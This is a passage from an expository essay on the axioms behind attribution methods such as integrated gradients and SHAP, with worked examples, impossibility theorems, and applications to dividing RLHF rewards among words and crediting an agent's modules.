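The first relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so shares must be allowed to be negative. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out that allowing negative shares also allows routes that double back. Suppose F = x₁x₂ and the route goes from (0, 0) around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0)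 to (1, 1). This route gives x₁ a share of −1 and x₂ a share of 2. The shares sum to 1, as balance requires, but x₁ gets a negative share even though raising it never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if moving features from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. When this axiom replaces implementation invariance, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are path methods in which each feature moves only towards its actual value, and averages of those methods.

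*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) refuted the other claim. Symmetry restricts the route only when two features have the same values and baselines, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap by also requiring a form of scale invariance that covers unit changes that move the zero point, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius. With this requirement, integrated gradients is the only symmetric method that uses a single route without doubling back.

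Restricting the method to a single route excludes the Shapley value, which averages over one route for each order of the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore also characterise integrated gradients without this restriction. One of their versions uses proportionality, which requires average sharing when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. That made sense for labels of equal quality, but they admit it seems less natural for features. An applicant's age and income have no common unit, so it is hard to justify crediting them in proportion just because a model adds them.

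### SHAP, neurons and duplicated features

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gives each input feature its Shapley value. The value of a subset S is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Their uniqueness theorem is a version of Young's in which strong monotonicity is called "consistency". *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects its proof. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou, who had introduced Data Shapley, applied the Shapley value to the units inside a network and called the method Neuron Shapley.

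Integrated gradients can also assign credit to neurons. In a picture of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues switched off the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the attributions around the right-hand light. The network's confidence in its answer rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. A neuron can therefore receive a large share of the credit even if the network can do without it, like one of two interchangeable coders.

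Redundant features create a problem for auditors. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with features A and B, then add a feature C that always equals B. Suppose A and B together raise the output by 90 and neither has any effect alone, so each gets 45. Adding C makes the three features like the planner and the two interchangeable coders, so A, B and C get 60, 15 and 15. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless-looking proxy for it, B's share has fallen by two thirds, although the model's decisions are the same for every person in the data.

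Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose dropping symmetry and using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, then C gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues add that A and B keep their original shares, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. It is true if C always comes last, but averaging equally over the three orders with B before C gives A 60 and B 30 instead.

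Even without duplicates, a Shapley value can be zero for a feature that settles the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen while an irrelevant feature gets a positive share. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it gives 2 if x₂ = 1 and −2 if x₂ = 0. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.5. Someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 1 because of x₁ alone:

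| Order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | +0.5 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | −0.5 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 |

The null-contributor axiom doesn't prevent this, because x₂ does change the expected score when x₁ is unknown.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method satisfies balance and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, a feature's positive share doesn't in general show that raising the feature would raise the output. People often draw that conclusion from a positive share.

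To see the main idea, suppose a model F has one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 2, and that F(2) = 10. By balance, the feature's share must be 10 − F(0). If F(0) = 5, the share is 5, and if F(0) = 15, it is −5. In either case, the output could be rising or falling near x = 2. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when a model ignores all features but one, that feature must get the same share as it would in a one-feature model.

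The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight pieces elsewhere, as is usually true of neural networks. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the shares has a guaranteed true-positive rate and a guaranteed true-negative rate that sum to at most 1, which is no better than guessing. These are worst-case guarantees over all models in the class, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP misleads about every model.

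Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the share has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. This result requires a condition on the average of the baseline, such as that it is zero, which their proposition leaves out. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well different methods predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images.

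So although the gradient violates balance, we can use it to answer a question that we can't answer with integrated gradients. In the example where the output goes flat after x = 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, which correctly shows that small changes have no effect. Integrated gradients gives a share of 1, which correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding which question to answer, then running the model on changed inputs. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, we can raise the income in the application and rerun the model.

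Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the theorem. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) avoids its assumptions by using scores that are neither balanced nor linear. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. But a method that the theorem doesn't cover may still answer such questions badly. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends the methods more generally, accepting such criticisms mainly as guidance for research and not as a reason to stop using them.

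*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely related features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose features B and C are near-copies. One training run may produce a model that relies on B, and another an equally accurate model that relies on C. A faithful ranking must then change between runs unless it leaves B and C unranked, which makes it incomplete.

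### Dividing a reward among words

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's finished answer. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides that score among the answer's words, phrases or sentences. The value of a subset of these parts is the reward model's score when blanks replace the rest of the answer. Each part's estimated Shapley value becomes a reward at the end of that part. In a film review, the method gave 4.0 to the word "moving" and −1.8 to "sit" in the phrase "disturbing to sit through".

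Cao and colleagues prove that this doesn't change which language model is best, but their proof uses only balance. With no discounting, any division that sums to the original score gives every answer the same total reward, so an equal split would be just as safe. The other axioms can matter only for how well and how quickly the model learns. The average test scores were:

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal split over words | SCAR |
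|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

All three methods satisfy balance, so the gains over an equal split must come from how the credit is divided. These scores come from reward models like those used in training, which could exaggerate the improvement. Separate language models rated SCAR's outputs better than those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for helpful answers. The experiments don't include leave-one-out or Banzhaf credit, so they don't show that the Shapley value in particular was needed.

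Assigning credit to single words also took more computation than assigning it to phrases. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with words and 7 with phrases, and the two versions reached similar rewards.

The method works less well for mathematical reasoning when a program checks only the final answer. If deleting the earlier steps leaves that answer in place, the answer gets all the credit and the reasoning gets none. A developer could instead keep some steps and have the model regenerate the rest. Cao and colleagues describe this as the ideal but don't use it.

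*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among whole candidate answers instead. If a set of answers earned the score of its best member, answers worth 0.9 and 0.5 would get shares of 0.65 and 0.25. The order of the candidates doesn't affect the reward, so symmetry is easier to justify for them than for words in a sentence.

### Crediting an agent's modules

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, test agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Their benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks. Llama3-8B, a small language model, runs every module by default. They replace it with a stronger model in each of the 16 possible subsets of modules and compute Shapley values from the success rates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shares in percentage points were:

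| Tasks | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Theorem proving | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |
| Operating system | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
| Online shopping | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 6.2 |

Apart from rounding, each row sums to the gain over an agent that uses Llama throughout. So a small share for planning means that Claude's plans were not much better than Llama's, or that better plans didn't help. It doesn't mean that the agent could do without a plan.

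Yang and colleagues then combined the modules with the highest shares, even if they came from different models. The combined agent beat every single-model agent on four of the seven kinds of task and tied with the best on two. In mathematics it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% scored by the agent that used Qwen2.5-32B for all four modules. Each share came from tests that mixed one model with Llama, so the shares didn't measure how modules from two strong models would work together.

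Changing the default from Llama to GPT-3.5 Turbo on the robot tasks changed the shares, but the ranking of the tested models mostly held for some modules. For reasoning, 92% of model pairs kept the same order, and for action 86% did. For reflection only 58% did, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

### What depends on how we divide the model into parts

Balance and the null-contributor axiom have a clear meaning however we divide a model. The total credit stays the same, and a word that has no effect still has none if we join other words into phrases. But balance applies to only one set of parts at a time. With integrated gradients, the credits for the neurons in a single layer add up to the whole change in output, so adding the credits from two layers counts that change twice.

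The shares that symmetry assigns depend on what counts as one part, which is also why data owners could gain by splitting essential data. If an answer earns 90 only when it contains three particular words, each word gets 30, but if two of them count as one phrase, the remaining word gets 45. SCAR's approximation, the Owen value, divides the reward first among groups of words and then within each group. With the phrase as one group, it would give the three words 45, 22.5 and 22.5, so it violates symmetry between words in different groups.

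Additivity has a natural meaning when a system averages the outputs of several models, because each feature's share is then the average of its shares in those models. Within a single model, its meaning depends on what we measure. Suppose a classifier starts from even odds that a review is positive, and each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds whether or not the other is present. On the probability scale, either word adds 38 percentage points alone but only 10 after the other. The person who wants the explanation has to choose the scale, because the axioms apply equally well to both.
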